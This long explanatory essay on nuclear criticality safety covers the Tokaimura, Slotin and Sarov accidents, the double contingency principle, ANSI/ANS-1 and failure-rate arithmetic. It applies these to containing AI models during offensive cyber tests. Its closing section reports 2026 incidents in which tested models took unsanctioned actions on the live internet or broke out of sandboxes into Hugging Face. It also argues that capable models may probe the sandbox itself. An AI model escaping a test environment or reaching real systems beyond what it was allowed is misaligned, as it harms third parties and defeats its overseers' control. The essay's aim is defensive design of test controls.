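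In 1999, the workers mixed the batches in the precipitation tank, which even the new manual did not allow. They chose the tank because it had a stirrer and was easy to empty, whereas the column's drain tap was only about 10 centimetres above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product bottles. They asked first, and Tsuchiya and colleagues report that an expert on the management side told them it was safe, apparently thinking that they meant the usual low-enriched uranium. Kobayashi and Tamura's *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission*, whose sources include a court ruling, similarly says that the company approved the change orally the day before the accident, and that the person who decided had misunderstood the solution's "concentration", a word the paper also uses for enrichment.

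The workers poured four batches into the tank on 29 September and started on three more the next morning. At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh batch, the solution went critical. Two of the workers died, 82 and 210 days later. The licence had treated a criticality accident as impossible, so the building had no criticality alarm and the company had no plan for stopping a reaction. This one went on for about 20 hours. The authorities evacuated 161 people from within 350 metres and advised about 310,000 to stay indoors. The 24 employees who helped end the reaction received doses of up to about 48 millisieverts (4.8 rem). The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* counts 119 people who received more than 1 millisievert.

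The workers told investigators that they had taken the risk partly because of the runs of 1995 and 1996. Sixteen kilograms had been fine in the column, so they expected the same amount to be fine in the tank. They had no training in criticality and no way of knowing that the column's shape had been protecting them. The loss of the mass limit had therefore made the loss of the safe shape more likely, so the two changes were not independent, even though they happened four years apart.

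Commercial pressure may have contributed to the JCO criticality accident. JCO's sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. A reorganisation in 1992 weakened internal checks. The manager responsible for safety also came to run quality control, and the safety committee lost its power to investigate accidents. According to the NRC, the regulator had not inspected the operation since 1992. *Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident* (Furuta, Sasou and Kubota, 2000) calls it a typical organisational accident.

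The Japanese Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999) finds it difficult to see how the company's response to competition led to the accident, though it presumes that the pursuit of efficiency had weakened employees' ethical awareness. The schedule does not explain much either. A JCO spokesman told reporters that the workers were in "a little bit of a hurry", but the order was not due until 30 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site*. The workers mentioned unpleasant working conditions and wanted to finish early so that new colleagues arriving in October could learn the job from the beginning. Pressure to save money is a plausible shared cause, but the workers' reasoning from the earlier runs is stronger evidence that the two failures were connected.

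Tsuchiya and colleagues argue more generally that recent major accidents come from "a systemic erosion of the defense" rather than from coinciding faults and errors. That description fits Tokaimura well, but it doesn't fit every accident equally. At Wood River Junction, the evaporator broke down at an unlucky moment, and even at Tokaimura, a better answer from one expert might have stopped the work. But both plants had already given up a control, so a single mistake was enough to cause an accident.

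The NRC found no hardware failure but concluded that the protection provided by the double contingency principle had been "compromised and lost". The Nuclear Safety Commission's remedy for equipment that handles solutions was to limit both volume and mass, so that safety would depend on physical limits rather than on workers remembering a number.

### What the 22 accidents have in common

Of the 22 accidents, 21 involved a liquid and one involved metal ingots. None involved dry powder, which contains little hydrogen to slow neutrons down. This record does not measure how safe powder is, because the review does not include how much material plants handled in each form.

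A powder process can also turn into a wet one. At Electrostal, near Moscow, a plant made uranium oxide powder and moved it around by vacuum. Two cloth filters were supposed to keep the powder out of the water in the vacuum system, and workers on every shift were supposed to have that water tested for uranium. In November 1965, 12 days after the plant switched to more highly enriched uranium, the water went critical. Investigators found one filter missing and the other loose, and nobody had tested the water since the switch. The vessel holding the water contained 56 kilograms of uranium. Managers had planned to add a third filter because of the higher enrichment, but the plant restarted without it.

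The accidents repeatedly involved vessels of unsafe shape. Before Russia's first accident, in 1953, nearly all its process vessels were wide, because wide vessels allowed higher production. By 1968 its plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. This was a large improvement, but a narrow vessel prevents an accident only while the liquid stays in it. At Y-12 and Wood River Junction the uranium was safe until somebody emptied it into a wider container. At Mayak in 1968, the supervisor still found a wide vessel to use, although few remained.

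Los Alamos had a fatal criticality accident in December 1958, while it was waiting to replace the large tanks in its plutonium process area with narrow equipment. The laboratory's criticality safety committee had reviewed the area about a month earlier and knew the tanks needed replacing, but administrative controls had worked for more than seven years and seemed good enough for another six to eight months. Then unexpected plutonium-rich solids got into a tank during an inventory. The plutonium ended up in a floating layer of solvent that was just too thin to go critical until an operator switched on the stirrer, which thickened the layer in the middle. The seven years without an accident had shown that the controls worked in normal operation, but not what would happen when operations were abnormal.

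Many of the accidents happened during unusual work, such as inventories, restarts and improvised repairs. McLaughlin and colleagues warn that 22 cases are too few for strong conclusions about this. An analyst still has reason to worry, because an event that is unlikely in a normal week may be quite likely in the week after a shutdown. At Y-12, restarting one wing sent uranium towards equipment that staff in the other wing believed was clean.

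Poor communication contributed to several accidents, and two came directly from laboratory results given over the telephone. In one, at Mayak in 1965, an operator rang the laboratory for the result on batch 1726 and got the figure for batch 1826. The true uranium content was 44 per cent, but he wrote down 0.32 per cent, about 138 times too low. He then loaded 2.2 kilograms of uranium into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kilograms, believing that he was well within it. The plant's mass limit was clear and he was trying to follow it, but he had to rely on the laboratory's figure to apply it. Nobody was seriously hurt.

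### Why accidents became rarer

Fifteen of the 22 accidents happened in the nine years from 1957 to 1965, nine in Russia and six in the United States. Six more happened over the next 34 years, three in Russia and one each in Britain, the United States and Japan. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the yearly rate fell by about a factor of ten. In 2020 the NCSD Education Committee still listed Tokaimura as the most recent accident anywhere and 1978 as the year of the last one in the United States.

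The early accident figures may be too low. In March 1953, two operators at Mayak noticed that a vessel of plutonium solution was foaming and heating up after a transfer. They did not recognise this as a criticality accident and decided not to report it. The accident was discovered only because one of them fell ill two days later. If other accidents of that period went unnoticed, the real improvement was larger than the recorded one.

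The cause of the improvement is much harder to establish. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the lessons of earlier accidents, more attention from managers, specialist criticality staff, better data on critical masses and the new written standards. The NCSD Education Committee also credits sturdier designs, stricter hazard analysis and closer oversight. Most of these changes came within the same few years, often at the same plants. A site that adopted the double contingency principle was probably also buying narrower tanks and hiring dedicated criticality safety staff, so the accident record can't show how much each change helped.

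Accidents became rarer in Russia at about the same time as in the United States. American standards did not apply to Soviet plants, so those standards alone cannot explain the fall in both countries. But Russia was developing its own rules while it replaced nearly all its wide vessels, so its experience doesn't show which change mattered more.

The yearly rate also doesn't account for how much work the plants were doing. No accidents were reported in the first decade of processing, before any national standard existed, and McLaughlin and colleagues think this was probably because operations were small and there was little material to handle. Comparing periods would require a rate per kilogram processed or per transfer of solution, which they do not give. The record supports the whole set of changes that plants made in the 1960s, including the double contingency principle, but it does not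 show how many accidents the principle prevented by itself.

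## Why do deliberate experiments have rules of their own?

The standard that contains the double contingency principle does not cover critical experiments, in which people deliberately bring fissionable material together, at or near the point of criticality, to study how the neutrons behave. That standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1, is the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Material Outside Reactors* (2014). Its scope clause excludes "the assembly of these materials under controlled conditions, such as in critical experiments". The IAEA's international guide, *Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material*, similarly excludes facilities that are "intentionally designed to be critical".

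The clause doesn't include a reason, but one is easy to infer. A process plant has to keep k below 1 in every credible condition, but a critical experiment often brings k to 1 on purpose, so the plant's rule would forbid it. Plants also need these experiments, because the measurements help set the limits for their tanks and containers.

A separate standard, ANSI/ANS-1, covers this work. The foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) adds that experimenters often cannot work out the right setting for a control or shutdown device beforehand, because finding it is the purpose of the experiment.

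### Three accidents at arm's length

On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks by hand around a 6.2 kg sphere of plutonium to build a reflector. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the neutron counters nearby that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He began to withdraw his hand, but the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the pile. He pushed it off quickly, but he had received about 510 rem and died 28 days later. An Army guard who was in the building but not involved in the experiment received about 50 rem.

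The only barrier at that moment was Daghlian's grip on the brick. The counters worked and he understood them, but they could only warn him.

Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how to assemble the same sphere inside two half-shells of beryllium. He held the upper shell with his thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of it rested on the lower shell, and the tip of a screwdriver under the opposite edge was the only barrier that kept it from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed, probably for less than half a second. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

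The third accident happened in 1997 at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, in a building with much better protection. According to the IAEA's *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001), technicians built the two halves of an assembly by hand, left the hall, and brought the halves together by remote control from behind concrete walls several metres thick. If the radiation rose too high, an automatic system dropped the lower half. The procedures also required a supervisor in the hall during manual assembly.

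On 17 June A. N. Zakharov broke that rule by working there alone. He was rebuilding an assembly from a 1972 experiment, with a uranium core inside a copper reflector. *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16* (Klein, 1998) lists first among the causes that Zakharov misread a dimension in the old notebook. He recorded the reflector's outside diameter as 265 mm instead of 205 mm, and the copper he put under the core was more than twice as thick as it should have been. As he was about to place the first copper shell on top, it slipped from his gloved hand and fell onto the core, and he died 66 hours later.

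Zakharov was relying on the number he had copied to keep the assembly safe. If it had been right, dropping the shell would probably have done no harm. Because it was wrong, holding on to the shell might only have given him more warning from the neutron counter. The automatic system dropped the lower half, but too late to protect him from the first burst. This did not stop the reaction, because the core, the thick copper and the fallen shell all went down together. The assembly stayed critical for six and a half days, until a team removed most of it with a remotely operated crane and a suction device.

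### Moving the people away

After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical systems by hand. Its crews worked from control rooms about a quarter of a mile from the assemblies. Hugh Paxton, who worked there in those years, recalls in a foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues that the operator during the first accidental burst cried out that it was a disaster. At that distance, each accidental burst turned out to be harmless.

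The accident record supports Paxton. McLaughlin and colleagues list 15 accidents with metal assemblies. All five deaths occurred in the five accidents where somebody was standing beside the assembly. In the other ten, the crew was at a distance or behind shielding, and nobody received a significant dose. One of these ten, at Livermore, California, in 1963, set 15 kg of uranium on fire and melted another 10 kg, yet the highest dose was 0.12 rem.

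In 1953, another operator working alone at Sarov also got a dimension wrong, fitting 5 mm stops to an assembly machine when the plan called for 10 mm. The resulting burst melted part of a plutonium core. But he was in the control room, and the highest dose anyone received was 1.6 rad, to his supervisor, who inspected the damage two hours later.

Working at a distance did not make mistakes rare. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) counts 26 unplanned or unexpectedly large bursts between 1943 and 1970, 14 of them during experiments and six in production plants. In one experiment at Los Alamos in 1952, two crew members each calculated that a stack of uranium discs could safely take one more. Both were wrong, so the second calculation did not catch the error in the first, as it should have, but the remote control protected the crew. When a burst occurred at Oak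 Ridge in 1961, the Commission noted that the laboratory had been designed for such events, which "cannot be considered entirely unexpected" in that kind of work.

### What ANSI/ANS-1 requires

ANSI/ANS-1 openly accepts a higher chance of an accidental burst than would be acceptable for a power reactor. The American Nuclear Society justifies this by the small amount of energy that the experimental assemblies produce. The assemblies hold little heat and few of the radioactive products that build up in a working reactor, so a well-designed facility can protect people with shielding and simple operating rules.

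Some of the rules are about organisation. Management must set one clear line of responsibility for safety and give the people in it the authority to match. Each facility needs written restrictions based on a safety assessment, and both management and the regulator must approve those restrictions. Each new programme of experiments needs its own document, independent review and approval. Staff need training.

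The rules for equipment deal more directly with single failures. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-1-2000 (R2024)* (2026) quotes them. Every assembly needs at least two shutdown devices that act automatically at a preset radiation level and that the crew can also trigger by hand. The devices must remove reactivity (roughly, lower k) faster than any expected operation could add it. At least two detectors must each be able to start a shutdown. The devices and detectors must work independently of the system that controls the experiment, and a loss of power to any device must shut the assembly down.

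The Society confirmed that each device must be strong enough to shut down the assembly alone, and that the assembly must end up subcritical by at least one dollar. A dollar is a unit of reactivity, equal to the gap between a chain reaction that needs the small share of neutrons that appear late and one that can grow without them. For uranium-235 it is about 0.7 per cent in k. A shut-down experiment may therefore have a k of about 0.993, whereas a process plant that relies on calculation has to stay below about 0.95.

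Los Alamos turned the standard's "rather general requirements" into detailed rules. Malenfant (1991), in *The Pajarito Site Operating Procedures for the Los Alamos Critical Experiments Facility*, describes how a crew there had to approach criticality. The crew measures the multiplication, M, after each addition of material. In the simplest case, M is the factor 1 ÷ (1 − k) from the arithmetic of subcritical chains, so 1/M falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The crew plots 1/M against the amount of material and extends the line to where it would reach zero. No step may cut 1/M by more than half until the crew can switch to a fine control. If M is 10, the next step may raise it to at most 20, and the one after that to at most 40. The crew does not need to know the critical mass in advance, because each measurement helps to set the size of the next step. In the 1952 accident, the crew had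 not drawn the graph, although the rules required it, and a later plot showed clearly that they should not have added the last disc.

People could be present for a step only if there was clear evidence that M would not exceed 10, or that the result would be a configuration already shown to be safe. For a compact lump of metal, an M of 10 corresponds to about 75 per cent of the critical mass. Malenfant warns that this limit does not guarantee safety, because dropping such a lump into a tub of water could still make it supercritical, so the crew also has to keep water and heavy reflectors away.

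A lock kept people out during remote operation. The key that opened the gate to each experimental building also worked the selector switch in the control room. While the switch was set for remote operation, nobody could take the key out and use it to open the gate.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Single failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| One clear line of responsibility | ANSI/ANS-1 | None directly |
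| Independent review of each new programme | ANSI/ANS-1 | A mistake in the plan |
| Two shutdown devices, each sufficient alone | ANSI/ANS-1 | One device sticks |
| Two detectors, each able to start a shutdown | ANSI/ANS-1 | One detector fails |
| Shutdown independent of the control system | ANSI/ANS-1 | The control system fails |
| Loss of power causes shutdown | ANSI/ANS-1 | The power fails |
| At least two people, any of whom can halt the work | Los Alamos | One person misses a danger |
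| Hand work only up to an M of about 10 | Los Alamos | A slip of the hand |
| Small steps, with a measurement after each | Los Alamos | One wrong prediction |
| One key for the gate and the remote controls | Los Alamos | Someone walks in |

Most of these rules guard against one failure, but the shutdown devices share a weakness. They act only after the radiation has risen, and a fast burst can be over by then. At White Sands in New Mexico in 1965, every shutdown device worked as designed, but the expansion of the hot metal had already ended the burst. A shutdown can also cause an accident. In 1951 a Los Alamos crew finished measuring two large pieces of uranium under water and triggered the shutdown. One piece lifted so quickly that the moving water swung the two closer together, and they went supercritical. The crew was watching on television, so nobody received a dose.

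Written rules also fail if experimenters skip them at the end of the day. On a Friday evening in 1968, two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70, another Russian weapons centre, stayed late to repeat the day's experiment with a plastic sphere inside the core. Both had theatre tickets for that night. They left the lower half of the reflector too high and did not switch the sensitive radiation monitor back on. The rules required a third specialist in the control room, but nobody was there. Both men died after the upper half of the reflector came down towards the core. They had disregarded a main rule of their trade, that "every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical."

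### The experiment and its boundary

An offensive cyber test is more like a critical experiment than a process plant. The tester has the model attack a simulated target, and a skilful attack is a useful result, so it can't also count as one of the two unlikely changes in the double contingency principle. A capable attack is normal operation for the test, by DOE's reasoning about changes that nobody can show to be unlikely.

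The double contingency principle can apply at the boundary between the model and anything outside the test, where an attack reaching a real system should be the unlikely event. The principle doesn't apply inside the boundary, because the experiment elicits the attack deliberately, so the experiment needs rules of the kind found in ANSI/ANS-1.

No published source appears to divide AI tests in this way, so the argument rests on the analogy. Los Alamos did make a similar division within a single building. Malenfant describes a vault in each experimental building for material that the current experiment was not using. The limits for the vault's shelves followed ANSI/ANS-8.1, the process standard, while the assembly machine nearby came under ANSI/ANS-1. The same material could fall under either standard, depending on whether anyone intended it to go critical.

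Several of the experimenters' rules would carry over to AI tests with little change. One person can be responsible for a test, and somebody outside the team can review the written plan. Any team member can have the authority to stop a run. An automatic stop can work independently of the software that runs the exercise, and the run can end if monitoring is lost, as an assembly shuts down when it loses power.

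The stepwise approach carries over less well to AI models. A measurement of 1/M predicts fairly well what adding the next piece of uranium will do, but a model's test score doesn't predict its successor's abilities nearly as well. The rule about unmeasured systems is more useful because it needs no forecast. Testers would assume that a new model can already do whatever they are about to test for, and before the first run they would set up a boundary adequate for a high score.

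The limit on hand work has a rough counterpart in AI testing. A test that gives the model internet access puts real systems within its reach from the start, much as hand assembly puts a person within reach of the burst. One mistake about the target may then be enough to cause an accident. This is a reason to test the model in a closed environment first and give it internet access only if the results leave a wide margin.

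### The case against this division

Requiring two independent protections around an AI test would go further than the nuclear precedent. Nuclear laboratories rely on distance or thick concrete for their own boundaries, and ANSI/ANS-1 does not require two independent walls. The stricter rule is justified for AI tests because a sandbox is a weaker barrier. A concrete wall several metres thick has hardly any credible way to fail, and the NRC accepts a single control in such cases. A sandbox is software that people configure, often afresh for each test, and one wrong setting can open it.

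It is also hard to separate an AI experiment from its boundary. A model that keeps its safety training may refuse to attack a target it recognises as real, and that restraint is part of the model under test. It makes more sense to define the boundary by function, as anything that keeps an attack from reaching a real system, even if it is part of the model. Even then, a tester could count the model's restraint as a control only by showing that it is unlikely to fail, which would be hard after the mixed behaviour of the models in Anthropic's incidents.

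A more serious problem is that the model's task is to find weaknesses in computer systems, and the sandbox is a computer system. A more capable model may therefore make the boundary more likely to fail, so the two sets of rules may no longer be fully separate. Shielding does not have this problem, because neutrons from an accidental burst do not search for gaps in it.

The nuclear argument also depends on a known worst case. The designers at Sarov planned for an accident that melted the whole assembly, which they expected to stop the reaction, and built the walls to contain the radiation. When an accident happened in 1997, the walls protected everyone except the man inside. The American Nuclear Society can tolerate more accidents in experiments because the possible harm is small and well understood. Nobody can yet say how much harm a capable model might do after leaving a sandbox, so AI developers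 have less reason to accept a higher accident rate than the people who run critical experiments.

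## How much protection does a second control add?

A second independent control around an AI test takes time and money, so a tester needs to know roughly how much safety it adds. Nuclear engineers estimate this for a plant with simple arithmetic that also works for a series of test runs. The failure rates below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, not measured from any plant or AI test.

### When two hidden failures overlap

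Suppose a plant has two controls, and an accident happens as soon as both are out of action. Each control occasionally fails unnoticed and stays out of action until somebody finds and fixes the fault. Let λ be the number of times a year that a control fails, and τ the average time in years that a fault lasts.

Control 1 is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to about λ1τ1. If it fails once in ten years and stays failed for a year, that fraction is a tenth. Control 2 fails λ2 times a year, and a fraction λ1τ1 of its failures come while control 1 is already down. This gives λ2 × λ1τ1 accidents a year. The failures can also happen in the opposite order, which adds λ1 × λ2τ2. Together:

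accidents per year ≈ λ1λ2(τ1 + τ2)

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications*, a 2015 guide for the agency's reviewers, gives the same formula. The formula is an approximation that holds when both controls work most of the time.

If each control fails once in ten years (λ = 0.1) and each failure lasts a year, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.02 accidents a year, or one in 50 years. A plant with only one of these controls would have an accident every ten years, so the second control cuts the rate by a factor of five. If the plant finds failures sooner, so that each lasts only a week, the rate with the same equipment falls to about 0.0004 a year, or one accident in 2,600 years.

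A second control that nobody checks adds little. One control with λ = 0.1 per year lasts ten years on average, and two such controls with no repairs last 15 before both have failed. The NRC therefore wants to know how often a plant tests its backup controls. Without that information, its reviewers must assume that a failure lasts for the life of the facility.

With weekly tests, a failed control goes undetected for about three and a half days on average, because it can fail at any point between two tests. Staff can also end the danger before the control is repaired by removing the hazardous material.

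The order of the failures can matter too. In one of NRC's examples, a machine that blends uranium powder can cause an accident only if a large amount of powder leaks onto the floor and water reaches it. The example assumes that a leak happens once in ten years and lasts an hour, and that a flood happens once in a hundred years and lasts eight hours. A leak followed by a flood then has a yearly chance of about one in ten million. A flood followed by a leak is more likely, at one in a million, because the water stays on the floor for longer.

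### When one failure disables both controls

The overlap formula counts only coincidences. It leaves out common-cause failures, such as a power cut that disables both controls at once. NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology*, a companion guide, adds a separate term for them:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A) × P(B) + P(shared failure)

The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the last term. It assumes that a fixed share of each control's failures, β, hits both controls at the same moment. Shared failures then happen βλ times a year, and each one is an accident straight away. For two similar controls:

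accidents per year ≈ βλ + 2(1 − β)²λ²τ

If β = 0.05, again as an illustration, one failure in 20 is shared. With λ = 0.1, shared failures alone cause 0.005 accidents a year, or one every 200 years. That is more than ten times the 0.0004 a year from coincidences when failures last a week.

More frequent checks barely help, because τ does not appear in the first term. If the plant fixes failures in a day instead of a week, the total falls only from 0.0053 to 0.0050. With β = 0.05, the second control cannot reduce the accident rate by more than a factor of 20 (1 ÷ β).

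NRC guidance gives rough failure rates for different kinds of control. A simple procedure fails every one to three years. Active equipment, such as an automatic valve, may fail a few times in the life of a plant. For passive equipment, such as a narrow tank, the benchmark is no failure of that type at the facility in 30 years. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, these rates give the following results for a pair of controls.

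| Pair of controls | Failures a year, each | Coincidences a year, if failures last a week | Shared failures a year, if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple procedures | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Active equipment | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| Passive equipment | 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |

Making both controls ten times more reliable cuts the chance that they fail independently at the same time by a factor of a hundred, but cuts the chance of a shared failure only by a factor of ten. Shared failures therefore matter more as the controls become more reliable. In practice β would differ from row to row. A power cut cannot disable a pair of narrow tanks, for example, although one design mistake could make both too wide.

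The NRC lets a plant treat two controls as independent if a shared failure is at least a hundred times less likely than both controls failing separately at the same time. For the active equipment in the table, this means that no more than about one failure in 26,000 could be shared. The allowance does not cover criticality accidents in new processes, where the double contingency principle is binding.

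The companion guide also lists arrangements that almost always stop two controls from being independent. Two people may follow the same faulty procedure, two devices may share software, or two instruments of the same model may measure the same thing. One fire or forklift may damage both controls. The guide does not count a second person's check as a separate control, because whatever misled the first person may also mislead the checker, and people tend to check work less carefully than they do it.

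### A hundred thousand test runs

An AI test consists of separate runs, so the expected number of failures depends on the number of runs as well as the failure rate. The NRC makes a similar point about batches of uranium solution. If operators get a sampling step wrong once in a hundred times, a plant that processes ten batches a year has one such error every ten years, and a plant that processes a hundred has one every year.

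Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs, and each control fails in one run out of 10,000. Suppose also, pessimistically, that in every run the model does something that would reach a real system unless a control stopped it.

| Protection | Calculation | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| One control | 100,000 × 1/10,000 | 10 |
| Two independent controls | 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 | 0.001 |
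| Two controls, 1% of failures shared | 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 0.1 |

If the two controls share 1 per cent of their failures, an accident is a hundred times more likely than if they were fully independent. An expected 0.1 accidents over the whole series means roughly a one in ten chance of having one. If the model challenged the controls in only one run out of a hundred, all three results would be a hundred times smaller, but their ratios would not change.

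These calculations assume that a failure in one run doesn't carry over to the next. But a misconfiguration persists until somebody corrects it. Suppose the first control's failures still begin with a chance of one in 10,000 per run, but each lasts for 1,000 runs. About ten such failures will begin during the series, leaving about 10,000 runs with only the second control. That control fails in one run out of 10,000, so the developer should expect about one accident instead of 0.001. The overlap formula gives the same answer if λ and τ are measured in runs instead of years.

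If the wrong setting is there from the first run and nobody finds it, the second control must protect all 100,000 runs by itself. The expected number of accidents is then 10, the same as if the developer had installed only one control.

A lasting misconfiguration also makes past success less informative. If a control has worked in 30,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs. But if all 30,000 runs used a sandbox that somebody set up once, they are only one trial of whether the team sets up sandboxes correctly.

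### Does double contingency mean "highly unlikely"?

US regulations require accidents with high consequences to be "highly unlikely". A criticality accident without shielding normally falls into this group, because a worker could receive more than 100 rem. Each plant has to define "highly unlikely" in its own safety analysis, and NRC offers this scale as an example:

| Term | Chance per year |
|---|---|
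| Not unlikely | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Unlikely | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

The companion guide calls these limits approximate. They also apply to each possible accident separately, and a plant may have hundreds of possible accidents. If a plant had 300, each at the limit for "highly unlikely", one would occur about every 330 years on average. NRC warns that "unlikely" on this scale does not mean the same as "unlikely" in the double contingency principle.

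Two controls do not guarantee that an accident is highly unlikely. If failures last a week, the pair of active controls in the earlier example has an accident rate of 0.0004 a year from coincidences alone, which is too high even for "unlikely". To reach "highly unlikely", the plant would have to fix each failure within about four hours and have almost no shared failures. The passive pair meets the "highly unlikely" limit if its failures are independent, but with β = 0.05 its accident rate is 50 times the limit.

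Tripp says in a set of NRC slides that double contingency can amount to "highly unlikely" if the protection is robust. NRC similarly accepts double contingency as a definition of "highly unlikely" only if the plant has enough of each quality the principle calls for, such as independence and short downtime.

When NRC was writing the current regulations, nuclear industry representatives asked it not to class criticality accidents as high-consequence events and not to attach quantitative likelihoods to double contingency. NRC responded by writing the separate requirement to stay subcritical. Its staff thought this would have the same effect, since the chance of an accident is never zero and the new requirement still implied some acceptable likelihood. NRC now concedes that the final text does not create the single requirement its staff intended, and says that both requirements apply to criticality.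 It still does not require plants to calculate probabilities.

The main argument against using numbers is that nobody knows the failure rate of a very reliable control. The companion guide says that 30 years without a criticality accident do not establish how often a particular component fails, because it may have failed several times without causing one. Those 30 years also do not show that the average time between failures is longer than 30 years.

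But counting controls without estimating their reliability can mislead a designer. In the table of paired controls, two simple procedures fail together about once in 25 years, even if their failures are independent. The plant is better protected by a single passive control, which fails once in 100 years. The double contingency principle would accept neither arrangement, because the procedures' failures are too frequent to count as unlikely and the passive control has no backup.

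The arithmetic is more reliable for comparing designs than for certifying one. Reducing how long failures last from a year to a week makes simultaneous failures about 50 times rarer for two reasonably reliable controls, whatever their exact failure rates.

### Can anyone measure independence?

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives a sociological critique of multiplying failure rates. On paper, adding a second control turns a failure chance of one in 10,000 into one in 100 million without any new tests. Downer argues that this result depends on the controls failing independently, which nobody can measure. Engineers could test both controls together and count joint failures, but these should be so rare that the test would take far too long. In the AI test example, supporting the claim of one in 100 million would take about 300 million independent runs without a joint failure.

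Supposedly impossible failures have happened several times in aerospace. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747. The industry had thought this so improbable that it trained pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket was lost after the same error shut down its main and backup guidance computers, which ran the same software.

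Engineers often respond by making the backup different from the original. Downer accepts that this helps but doubts that it makes the two fully independent. Designers with similar training tend to make similar choices, and the same storm may still hit both devices.

Extra parts can also bring new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the aircraft is lost on about 2.8 per cent of flights, either because an engine explodes or because both fail. With four, total engine failure is much rarer but explosions are more common, and the loss rate rises to 3.9 per cent.

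Downer still considers redundancy an effective engineering tool. Airliners are generally as safe as regulators predict, and he thinks this is mainly because new designs are close to older ones with long service records. Regulators of newer technologies have less experience and must rely more on calculation.

Safety engineers already accept much of this criticism, especially for software. According to the IAEA's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), designers of older nuclear control equipment expected shared failures to develop slowly, through corrosion or wear. A software fault can instead lie hidden in every copy of a program until one event triggers them all. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, agree that running identical programs on identical inputs gives no protection against such a fault. They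 describe a 2020 landing in which all three main flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost together. The problem had not appeared in more than 8.7 million previous flights with that software.

Their remedy is to use different programs, different inputs or a separate device that watches for errors, along with careful development. Evidence suggests this works, but less well than full independence would. In one experiment, 27 students wrote programs to the same specification, and testing found more shared faults than chance would explain. A later study of over 36,000 programs found that using several versions helped less as each version became more reliable, the same pattern in the table of paired controls. Both studies used students or hobbyists, so professional aircraft software might behave differently. Ashmore and colleagues know of no standard way to measure how much protection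 diversity provides. The main standard for aircraft software therefore usually treats it as an addition to other safeguards.

A second control also protects against being wrong about the first, and this benefit does not depend on an exact calculation. NRC gives this as a reason for keeping controls independent. Suppose a control expected to fail once in ten years actually fails every year. A plant that relies on it alone has an accident every year. Adding a second, independent control that fails once in ten years cuts this to about one accident every 260 years, if each failure of either control lasts a week. *Chasing the Black Swan* describes a similar strategy, in which engineers use independent layers of defence as a hedge against uncertainty, together with a cautious numerical estimate of the risk.

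This is a good reason for AI developers to add a second control even though they cannot calculate its exact benefit. They have no equivalent of the airliners' long service record and no measured β for their sandboxes. The arithmetic can still help them decide what to improve first. In the example with β = 0.05 and failures lasting a week, halving the number of shared failures prevents more accidents than switching to daily checks or adding a third control that the same causes could disable.

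## What controls were in place when AI tests went wrong in 2026?

Nobody has measured how often the controls around AI tests fail, but three sets of incidents in 2026 show which controls testers had in place when models reached real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one of the tests, and Anthropic ran others with an outside partner, Irregular. OpenAI ran its own, and its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

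The developers' automated filters were off in every case, but the other barriers between the models and the internet differed. AISI had no engineered barrier, Anthropic believed it had one, and OpenAI had several that shared a weak point. This classification is an interpretation, because none of the three analyzed its own incident in terms of contingencies, though Anthropic did note that its models had used an open path whereas OpenAI's had broken out.

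| | AISI | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed on purpose | Filters, isolation from the internet | Filters, monitoring for misuse | Filters, some of the models' refusals |
| Relied on | The models' restraint | A sealed environment | Sandboxes, network limits, separation between runs |
| Failed | The models' restraint | The seal, then the models' restraint | A shared package service |
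| Limited the harm | Cautious outsiders, a security alert | A software registry's own checks, one model stopping | Hugging Face's security team |

### AISI: internet access by choice

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran the same hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, on two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

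AISI deliberately switched off the developers' filters, and it deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and work as a human attacker would. All its other evaluations had finer network controls, so it knew how to build the controls that this one lacked.

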